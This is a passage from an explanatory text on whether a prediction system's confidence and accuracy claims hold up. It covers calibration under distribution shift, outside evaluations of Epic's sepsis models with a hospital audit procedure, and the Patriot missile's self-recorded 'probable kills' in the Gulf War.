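Most research on confidence under shift concerns changed inputs, and the usual starting point is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). The paper compared several ways of producing confidence estimates on data made progressively less like the training data. For images, it applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 distorted versions of each of two test sets, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten categories) and ImageNet. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the distorted versions exceeded.

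| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout here means running the network many times with random parts switched off and averaging the results. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks that started training from different random values. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, worked well on mildly distorted images but much less well on severely distorted ones. Every method got worse as the shift increased, and good calibration on the ordinary test set did not usually carry over to shifted data.

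The results on other kinds of data were more mixed. On a set of 37 million online advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues simulated change by replacing some of the categorical data with random values. Temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse (median ECE 0.113, against 0.097 without it), and the ensemble did not improve ECE (0.100), though it had a better Brier score. They also trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on DNA sequences that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 percent of the answers with at least 0.9 confidence were right.

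Some newer image networks are an exception to the rule that calibration gets worse with shift. Hekler and colleagues found that three recent networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and also tested these networks on 95 corrupted versions of the collection. As the corruption increased, accuracy fell but so did ECE. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy, as it does in older networks, and this partly cancelled the existing underconfidence. On a separate test set with a milder, natural shift, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. One newer network, ConvNeXt, remained underconfident even under severe shift. This effect isn't reliable protection for a buyer, because it depends on the original underconfidence being similar in size to the rise in relative confidence that the shift causes.

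Unlike corrupted images, the test images in experiments by Su and colleagues looked normal. Yet accuracy on subtypes missing from the training data fell by up to 40 points, while confidence fell by about 16 at most. This pattern held for all five network designs, from AlexNet, published in 2012, to a small ConvNeXt. The largest dataset had 25 broad categories, with 383 subtypes available for training and 3,872 others reserved for testing.

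Su and colleagues then tested whether confidence falls by the same amount for any equal loss of accuracy. They corrupted images of the familiar subtypes until a ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the unfamiliar ones. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images and by 9.9 points on the unfamiliar subtypes. Confidence is therefore a poorer warning when the new cases are clear pictures of something slightly different. Many of the changes that organisations encounter after deployment are probably of this kind, such as a new model of truck.

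Performance fell much more in some categories than in others. The "big cat" category had three subtypes in training, and on unfamiliar subtypes its accuracy fell from 96 to 5 percent while ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.81. The model may have classified many of these animals as cats, which are a separate category in the dataset. The "dog" category had 117 subtypes in training, and its accuracy fell only from 99 to 96 percent. To test whether variety was the cause, Su and colleagues kept the number of training images per category fixed and increased the number of subtypes from one to four. The gap in ECE between unfamiliar and familiar subtypes shrank from 0.31 to 0.23.

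A buyer could therefore ask how many varieties of each category the developer trained on, though the count is only a rough guide. Keeping just the better-sampled half of the categories cut average overconfidence from about 22 points to 10, but the count did not reliably show which individual category would fail.

Recalibration partly helped. A temperature fitted on familiar subtypes reduced ECE on unfamiliar ones from 0.217 to 0.178 in the 25-category dataset, and from 0.193 to 0.083 for the wild species. When Su and colleagues fitted the temperature on the unfamiliar subtypes themselves, using their labels, ECE on those subtypes fell to between 0.02 and 0.05. But that much higher temperature made the network underconfident on familiar subtypes, where ECE rose to about 0.10. No single temperature suited both groups, so an operator would have to know which images were unfamiliar before choosing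 one.

### What the remedies improve

Ensembles have the longest record of success. If one network gives an odd image 0.95 for "truck" and another gives it 0.95 for "car", their average gives the two labels nearly equal probability. Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit from five networks, and doubling the width of a single network did not have the same effect. Roschewitz and colleagues found that even groups of three improved calibration on realistic shifts. However, an ensemble of five needs about five times the computing for every prediction, and it can't help when its members share a mistake. For example, five tomato classifiers that all rely on redness will make the same mistake about the toy car.

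Pretraining on a large and varied collection helps too. Roschewitz and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch with networks adapted from foundation models (large models trained on broad data). The adapted networks were better calibrated under shift whichever recalibration method they used, and after a further test, the researchers attributed this to pretraining rather than model size. In the subtype experiments, pretraining reduced the rise in ECE from 0.19 to 0.13. Accuracy fell almost as far as it did without pretraining (28 points instead of 30), but confidence fell further (14.5 points instead of 11.2).

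Pretraining on a large collection presumably helps partly because it leaves fewer conditions unfamiliar to the network. If so, it will help less with conditions that are rare in that collection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images and found that heavy simulated cloud still caused severe miscalibration. For one model, expected calibration error (ECE) under the heaviest cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped somewhat. Another approach replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty usually grows with distance from the training examples. This roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

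Other remedies change the training. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct category slightly below 1, and entropy regularisation penalises a network for concentrating its probability on one category. Roschewitz and colleagues found that using both gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of eight tasks for networks trained from scratch and not recalibrated. On two tasks, it halved the ECE of ordinary training. Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the cases used for recalibration gave a similar benefit without retraining. Methods designed for shift did not reliably do better than this.

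These gains often came with worse calibration on familiar data. A method that lowers confidence everywhere improves calibration on a shifted test set, where confidence is too high, but worsens it on the original one. The single temperature in the subtype experiments had the same trade-off. The texture photographs often made calibration worse in ensembles, even on shifted data. The best combination overall was an ensemble of adapted foundation models, with temperature scaling applied to each model before averaging.

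Xie and colleagues built a method on their finding that calibration is best early in training. They save an early copy of the network, continue training, and penalise the network for moving away from the copy's probabilities. A second penalty is based on how close each case lay to the centre of its category in the early network. They fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on one set of school science questions and tested it on other sets. On harder science questions, ECE fell from 0.18 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.09, while accuracy fell by about 2 points. On common-sense questions, ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.12 and accuracy was slightly higher. Those are large improvements, but an average gap of 12 points between confidence and accuracy would still matter to someone acting on the confidence estimate.

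The same method barely improved the detection of unfamiliar images, raising the AUROC for telling them from familiar ones by 1.3 points on average. *CALIBER* (2026) also reports partial success, after training a language model's confidence on mathematics problems. Calibration improved on two sets of questions from other fields, science and trivia, but some miscalibration remained.

Li and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that larger models, ensembles and training on unrelated images fail to address the underlying problem, because training a classifier to separate its own categories doesn't require it to learn what lies outside them. This is consistent with the better results, because Roschewitz and colleagues measured average calibration on images that still belonged to one of the network's categories. A remedy can improve average calibration on those images while the network still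 gives the toy car a confidence of 0.99.

### Which shifts allow correction without new labels

If the base rate changes but each category looks the same as before, an evaluator can correct the confidence estimates without new labels. The same is possible for some changes in the inputs, if the old data include enough of the new conditions. Suppose 90 percent of a camera's old images were taken by day and 10 percent at night, and answers with 0.90 confidence were right 95 percent of the time by day and 60 percent at night. Overall, they were right 91.5 percent of the time. If the camera moves to a site where half the images are taken at night, the evaluator can give each old night image a weight of 5 and each old day image a weight of 5/9. The expected accuracy at 0.90 confidence is then 77.5 percent, and the evaluator can recalibrate to that figure using only the old labels.

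Reweighting the old data to match a new site fails if the site has snow and the old data have none, because there are no snowy images to count more heavily. Su and colleagues make the same point about unfamiliar subtypes, which have almost no close matches among the labelled cases. A better-trained network may give more sensible confidence estimates in snow, but only labelled images from snow can show whether it does.

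When the relation between input and outcome changes but the inputs don't, unlabelled data don't show the change. The pneumonia model receives the same mix of patients and produces the same mix of scores whether the new drug halves deaths, doubles them or has no effect, so no method that uses only inputs and scores can tell these cases apart, however many patients it covers. If a clinical trial found that the drug halves deaths, the hospital could halve the model's estimates as a stopgap, but it would need its own patients' outcomes to find out whether the trial's result holds there.

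## Testing a developer's accuracy claim before relying on it

A hospital about to adopt a prediction model has only the developer's headline accuracy figure and no record of how the model performs on the hospital's own patients. The best-documented case of such a figure failing an outside test is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical-records company Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. An early warning would be valuable because early treatment saves lives and the first symptoms are vague.

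The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression that reads a patient's electronic record every 15 to 20 minutes and computes a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the threshold score at which staff get an alert. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

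Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). With the threshold at 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients (12 percent) had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or about two thirds.

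Most of the model's 843 correct alarms were also for patients whom doctors treated promptly anyway. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics within three hours of the onset of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60 percent of the patients the model missed did get antibiotics in time. That leaves about 680 who had neither timely antibiotics nor an alert. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the roughly 870 patients whose treatment was late or absent.

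### How the first figure came out too high

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh blamed the way Epic had defined sepsis. He said Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Billing practices differ between hospitals. Clinicians also miss some cases, and hospitals don't bill those as sepsis, so a test based on bills counts these patients as free of sepsis and treats a low score from the model as correct.

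The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the likely reasons for its poor results outside Epic. This is label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain traces of the answer it is supposed to predict. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. At 2:15 the model processes the order and the score crosses the threshold. At 3:00 the patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who counts every score before 3:00 will record a correct prediction with 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score crossed the threshold.

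The size of this effect depends on which scores the evaluator counts. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. They took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time and moved the cut-off progressively earlier. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs of treatment.

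| Scores counted | AUROC | Alarms correct | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Among scores from before any sign of treatment, 5 percent of alarms were correct. Since 4.9 percent of all patients had sepsis, staff would have done about as well by picking patients at random. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, at least one sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who counts only scores from before the patient met the criteria therefore still includes many that came after a clinician had acted.

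Leakage explains only part of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. The record also contains less information early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 before the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall came from predicting earlier, and the remaining 0.06 from its reliance on what clinicians had done.

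Using each patient's highest score may have lowered these figures further. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without it stayed a median of 86 hours and so had many more scores. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* that a longer stay tends to produce a higher maximum by chance alone. This could be why the AUROC dropped slightly below 0.5, which would otherwise mean that the model ranked patients backwards.

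Press coverage made the numbers harder to interpret. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported the AUROC of 0.87 as the model's ability to correctly identify a high-risk patient 87 percent of the time. The model caught 79 percent of the patients with sepsis, and 84 percent of its alarms were false. A buyer who sees a percentage in a sales document should ask whether it is an AUROC.

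Outsiders can't rerun Epic's test, so we don't know how much each of these choices contributed to its AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. But Kamran and colleagues showed that timing alone can change the AUROC by 0.25 for the same model and patients.

### Epic's response

In Wired, an Epic spokesperson disputed the 2021 results. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company said its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives and pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. It also said Michigan had set a low threshold, which would tend to produce more false alarms.

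The threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Michigan's choice of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, according to Kamran and colleagues. A higher threshold might have made a larger share of the alarms correct, but the model would have caught fewer cases, and it was already catching only about a third.

The Prisma result concerns a different claim, that the model saves lives. An inaccurate alert could help patients if it made staff check them more often, and deaths could also fall for reasons unrelated to the alert. A hospital needs a comparison group to test this claim, whether the model's AUROC is high or low.

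According to the University of Michigan, Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered the definition of sepsis it used imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A headline figure can therefore be correct for the developer's test and still be of little use to the buyer.

### How Epic's other claims held up

*Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 outside evaluations of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for the five models with more than one evaluation.

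| Model (first version where there are two) | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that three models (sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care) performed below Epic's reported ranges, but that count summarizes the table poorly. The readmission model fell short by only 0.03, and the top of its pooled range and the bottom of Epic's both round to 0.73. The model for missed appointments fell short by 0.15 but isn't counted because Epic published no range for it.

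Outside tests sometimes support a developer's claim, as they did on average for the deterioration index, but even this model's results varied a lot. Among surgical patients in seven Yale New Haven hospitals, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. Its lowest AUROC overall, 0.63, came from 500 patients with COVID-19. A hospital that relied on the average of 0.79 could badly misjudge the model's accuracy for its own patients.

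The pooled sepsis figure needs some caution too. Nine of its eleven results come from one study of a hospital network. The other two come from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping dates, so some patients are probably counted twice. The pool uses an AUROC of 0.62 from Kamran and colleagues' study, but they also reported 0.87 and 0.47.

University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in the nine-hospital study, the model did worse where sepsis was more common. In Patel and colleagues' data, the model had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 at two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12 percent, and 0.72 at two others with rates of 4 and 5 percent. A higher base rate doesn't change AUROC by itself, so the patients must have differed in some other way. Hospitals with more sepsis may have sicker patients, among whom it is harder to pick out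 the ones developing it.

Most of the 22 evaluations did not report calibration.

### What version 2 fixed

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with a set of decision trees, addressed earlier criticisms of the method, and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version as of August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

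Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits in four US health systems, each of which had tuned it first. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each one that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. The last column counts every score above that threshold as an alarm, and an alarm as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours.

| Health system | AUROC per encounter | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV per encounter | PPV per prediction, 4 hours |
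|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 2% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 2% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version. The AUROC was just below that range at Michigan, within it at Oregon and above it at the other two sites. Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a body-fluid culture. It would have fallen further if the model relied heavily on clinicians' orders, so Epic seems to have fixed most of the leakage.

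The mix of patients probably helped as well. This study included emergency visits, and at Emory and MetroHealth half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less. Many of these patients were presumably at low risk and easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. Even version 1 reached an AUROC of 0.84 at one of the four sites, above the top of the range Epic originally claimed. The increase from Michigan's 0.63 doesn't mean the old model had improved, since only the patients and the method of testing had changed.

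### Counting patients or counting alarms

The PPVs of 13–26 percent and 2–4 percent come from evaluating the same scores in two ways. Evaluating per encounter means checking whether a patient's score ever crossed the threshold and whether that patient later developed sepsis. Evaluating per prediction means checking, for every score above the threshold, whether sepsis followed within a set time, called the horizon.

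Suppose the model scores two patients every 15 minutes. Anna's score stays above the threshold from hour 20 until she develops sepsis at hour 40, which triggers 80 alarms. Ben's score is above it for two hours, which triggers 8 alarms, but he never develops sepsis. PPV per encounter is 50 percent, because one of the two flagged patients developed sepsis. PPV per prediction with a four-hour horizon is 18 percent, because only 16 of the 88 alarms came within four hours before Anna's sepsis. If the horizon is the whole stay, all 80 of Anna's alarms are correct and PPV per prediction is 91 percent.

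As the example suggests, the time horizon affects PPV more than counting predictions instead of patients does. When Wong and colleagues counted every prediction but allowed the rest of the stay for sepsis to appear, PPV was 13 to 26 percent, the same range as when they counted by encounter. Emory was a partial exception, since its PPV fell from 25 to 14 percent when they counted predictions, then to 4 percent with the four-hour horizon.

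The right figure for a hospital to use depends on what staff do after an alarm. If the alarm puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the whole-stay figure is relevant, and staff will watch four to eight patients for each one who develops sepsis. If every alarm calls a nurse to the bedside to look for sepsis in the next four hours, staff will answer 24 to 69 alarms for each correct one.

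Per-encounter scoring can also distort AUROC. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested an untuned version 2 on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. The per-patient method took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore didn't count false alarms more than eight hours before onset. The model also had little time to raise false alarms for patients without sepsis, whose median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis.

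Short stays among patients without sepsis made the model look more accurate at Tufts, but long stays among such patients probably made it look less accurate in Kamran and colleagues' study of admitted patients. A buyer can't correct for this by assuming that figures based on each patient's highest score are always too high. In intensive care data from Berlin, Do and colleagues found that one model had a similar AUROC whether they used each patient's highest score or every score (0.67). Its AUROC was lower (0.61) when they used a single prediction at a fixed time before onset. The same model had reached 0.84 on the US data it was built from.

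Two evaluations may not be comparable even if both measure accuracy per prediction. Wong and colleagues' AUROC with a four-hour horizon was 0.75 to 0.86, well above the 0.62 at Tufts. Tuning may explain part of the gap. The Tufts researchers also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so their result was not raised by sepsis and high scores both being most common soon after arrival.

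Hospitals often mute repeated alarms to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, which greatly reduced the number of alarms, but most of the remaining ones were false. In the Tufts data, the same rule lowered AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance, probably because alarms that sounded too early to count as correct muted later ones that would have sounded shortly before sepsis began. An evaluator should therefore test the alarms as staff will receive them, with any muting switched on.

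### A vendor's sepsis model for children

Sepsis has a much lower base rate in children. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency departments of a large children's health system. After the health system introduced the model, 1,114 of 331,061 visits (0.34 percent) involved sepsis. If a model caught 80 percent of these cases and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other visits, about 95 percent of its alarms would be false.

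The evaluators scored the model with definitions that reflected the hospital's threshold and the actual timing of alerts, and found that it performed substantially worse than the vendor's figures. Even so, care improved after the launch. Children with sepsis received their first large dose of fluid 17 minutes sooner on average. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change at the edge of statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6 to 4 percent of sepsis cases, but this could have been chance.

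Like the Prisma study, this evaluation doesn't establish whether the model caused the improvement. The model's alerts prompted clinicians to gather for a "sepsis huddle", and the huddles may have helped regardless of how accurate the alerts were. The evaluation compared the periods before and after the launch, so other changes in care could also have contributed. A hospital might still reasonably keep a model that fails its accuracy claim because the alerts prompt these huddles. It should then judge the model by treatment times and stop quoting the vendor's accuracy figure.

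A vendor's model can also fail in the group where doctors most need help. In *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model*, a vendor's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.575 among children whom emergency doctors had given fluids and were sending to intensive care, but who had not yet received antibiotics. A model that the hospital built for this group reached 0.818. The local model had an advantage because its developers trained it on these patients. But limiting the test to children without antibiotics is a good way to exclude cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

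### An audit before adoption

A hospital can check a developer's claim in six steps. The first four use the developer's documents, and the last two require the hospital's own data. Much of the procedure would also suit other buyers of prediction systems.

1. Find out what counted as a case and who decided. If the label comes from billing codes or from clinicians' orders, ask for results under a clinical definition. Even the better definitions can depend on clinicians. The one that Wong and colleagues used, Sepsis-3, requires a rise in a score for organ failure, and their data counted an infection only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Patients with sepsis whom nobody ever treated were therefore missing. Doctors can look for such patients by reviewing a random sample of records from people who were not treated.

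2. List the model's inputs and mark those that exist only because a clinician acted, such as an antibiotic order. Then recalculate the results using only scores from before the first such action. Ask for the warning time as well. At Emory, half of version 2's correct warnings came less than two hours before sepsis, and a quarter came less than 42 minutes before. A warning that arrives after staff could have used it has no value, however accurate it is.

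3. Count the cases that the test left out. Epic advises users of version 2 to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These made up 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity falls from 60 percent to 54 percent at Emory and 42 percent at Michigan. A hospital with a slow laboratory should expect to lose more cases in this way.

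4. Ask whether the figures count patients or predictions, and over what horizon. If the answer doesn't match what staff will do after an alarm, ask the developer to recalculate. Both versions of the Epic model show how much this matters. For version 1, Singh estimated that staff would evaluate 8 flagged patients to find one with sepsis at some point in the stay. Healthcare Innovation gives a figure of 109 if they responded to repeated alarms and looked for sepsis within four hours.

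5. Run a shadow trial, in which the system scores live cases but nobody sees its output. Patel and colleagues recommend this as a minimum before clinical use. Live data are a better test than old records, which may include entries that staff added or corrected later. Hiding the output also protects the labels. A visible alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders help turn the patient into a recorded case. The alert would then get credit for predicting a case that it had helped to create.

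Wong and colleagues could not avoid this problem, because their hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. They found that the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after version 2 was introduced. This is only partly reassuring, because version 1 had already been sending alerts, so the earlier rate may have had the same distortion.

The length of the trial depends mainly on the number of positive cases. Van Calster and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200. The Tufts hospitals recorded 1,049 cases of sepsis in eleven weeks, so they would have reached 200 in about two weeks. The two children's emergency departments recorded 1,855 in 39 months and would have needed about four months. Any subgroup that matters needs enough cases of its own, which can make the trial much longer.

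6. Set the threshold from the shadow trial. The version 2 score that caught 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so neither hospital could have borrowed the other's setting. Epic recommends starting an evaluation at 25. Although the score runs from 0 to 100, it isn't a percentage risk: at Tufts, 14.5 percent of the patients who reached 25 developed sepsis. Staff who see the number should know what it has meant on their own wards.

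The 60 percent in Wong and colleagues' study was a common yardstick, and a hospital has to choose its own balance between missed cases and false alarms. One method is to calculate the net benefit, in which w is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of a correct one:

net benefit = correct alarms − w × false alarms

Per 1,000 encounters at Michigan, version 2 would produce about 25 correct alarms and 163 false ones, counting each patient once. If the hospital considers one early catch worth nine needless checks, w is 1/9 and the net benefit is 25 − 163/9, or about 7, so the alarms are worth having. If it considers a catch worth only five needless checks, w is 1/5 and the net benefit is 25 − 163/5, or about −8, so the hospital would do better without the model at this threshold.

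The hospital should repeat the calculation for several thresholds, choose the best, and confirm it on later weeks of the shadow trial, because a threshold almost always looks slightly better on the data used to select it. If no threshold gives a positive result, the hospital should leave the alerts off. If one does, the result holds for the patients and practices of those weeks, and only continued monitoring can show whether it lasts.

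## Recording outcomes independently of the system

Monitoring a system requires labels, and the easiest labels to get often come from the system's own log of outcomes. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot air defence system's log contributed to official claims of a near-perfect success rate, which the US Army lowered repeatedly over the following year.

Iraq had modified its Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, to fly farther. About 80 of them came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. Physicists who had studied the dispute over Patriot's performance for the American Physical Society estimate that Patriot batteries "engaged" about 44, meaning that they launched at least one interceptor at each (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*). The exact number was still classified when they wrote.

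### What a "probable kill" recorded

The Patriot interceptors of 1991 could destroy a Scud's warhead from about 5 to 10 metres away. When an interceptor's radar fuse sensed a target nearby, it set off an explosive that threw out about 45 kilograms of metal pellets. If the fuse found no target in time, the interceptor blew itself up, so hits and misses both ended with an explosion in the sky.

The ground station could not directly observe whether the Scud's warhead survived. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992), the system could determine only that an interceptor had exploded near the point where it calculated the target should be, and it then recorded a "probable kill". The Patriot program's chief engineer said the system would still record a probable kill if the fuse went off at up to six times the required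 distance, where a kill was extremely unlikely or impossible. Pellets spread out as they travel, so the number that strike a given area falls with the square of the distance, and at six times the distance a warhead would be hit by one thirty-sixth as many.

An interceptor could also explode beside the wrong object. The modified Scuds tended to break up as they re-entered the atmosphere, and the committee found that at least 45 percent of the 158 interceptors fired in the war went after debris or false targets. If the radar was tracking an empty fuel tank as a missile, an explosion beside the tank could be logged as a probable kill.

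More detailed radar data could have shown whether the object slowed down or broke apart after the explosion, but US crews rarely kept any. Sullivan and colleagues report that Patriot units did not routinely run data recorders, apparently for fear that the recorders would make the system malfunction. Crews could press a button to print the current radar data, but few had time to do this under fire. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, examined the Army's files for the Congressional Research Service. He found printouts for only about 20 percent of the warheads that the Army claimed to have destroyed. Only one printout showed that an interceptor's fuse had gone off on its target.

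Crews and television viewers saw the same explosions that the log recorded, so their apparent agreement with it was not independent confirmation. Pedatzur (1992), an Israeli defence analyst, testified that a team of experts in Israel tracked the Scuds' flight paths during the war. On the first day that Patriots operated there, the batteries reported hitting warheads that flew on and exploded on the ground. The team concluded that a reported hit meant only that the interceptor had exploded where and when intended.

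### How the official figure fell

On 20 January 1991, a US military spokesman in Riyadh said that Iraq had launched ten Scuds at Saudi Arabia, that Patriots had shot down nine, and that the tenth had fallen in the sea. When reporters described a crater about ten feet deep in the city and pieces of missile nearby, he replied that the command had no information about it. Hildreth's collection of official statements contains many similar exchanges. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the US commander, once put the Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President Bush put it at 41 out of 42.

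On 18 January, Schwarzkopf announced that a Patriot had destroyed a Scud fired at Dhahran, but that Scud may never have existed. Defense One (2023) calls it a "phantom Scud" and notes that the missile-defence lobby still claims two Patriots brought it down.

The House committee reports a later fall from 100 percent to 96, 80, 70 and finally 52 percent, with "high confidence" in only 25 percent, though these numbers don't all measure the same thing.

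| Date | Claimed success | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | 100% | Scuds engaged, according to official statements |
| March 1991 | 96% | Scuds engaged |
| May 1991 to February 1992 | About 70% | Warheads destroyed, disabled or diverted (over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel) |
| April 1992 | 59% | The same, after a second Army study (70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel) |
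| April 1992 | 52% | Warheads destroyed or disabled |
| April 1992 | 25% | Warheads destroyed or disabled, with "high confidence" |

The committee's 80 percent seems to be the success rate for Saudi Arabia alone. With about 28 engagements there and 16 in Israel, rates of 80 and 50 percent average to 69 percent overall.

The Army's "high confidence" rating was also weaker than it sounds. The deputy project manager told auditors it meant that the Army was more confident of the outcome than in other cases, not that it was absolutely confident. Of the roughly 11 engagements with this rating, GAO, the congressional audit office, found strong evidence for about 4, or 9 percent of all engagements. Strong evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing that a Scud slowed sharply and shed debris after the explosion. The other 7 had weaker evidence,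 such as radar data showing that an interceptor had come close.

### How the scorers went wrong

The Army's first study relied heavily on a draft report about damage on the ground. GAO told Congress that this report treated a warhead as destroyed by a Patriot unless someone found damage, although some units never looked for any. One engineer did the fieldwork over 5 days in February and 19 days in March. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled the crater and removed the debris. His report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, but the project manager cited it for all of them. One photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead showed a fuel tank.

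Suppose Patriots engage ten Scuds over a desert and miss them all. Searchers reach only three of the impact points and find a crater at each. The scorers count the other seven Scuds as destroyed because no one found their craters, so the recorded success rate is 70 percent when the true rate is zero. Hildreth found that in about 20 percent of the claimed warhead kills, the predicted impact point could have been in open or thinly populated country.

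The House committee notes that Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up in flight, and that their warheads turned out to be duds or only partly burned. If a Patriot had fired at one of these Scuds, the scorers would have treated its condition as crucial evidence of a kill. The unengaged Scuds were the natural comparison group for estimating how often warheads failed on their own.

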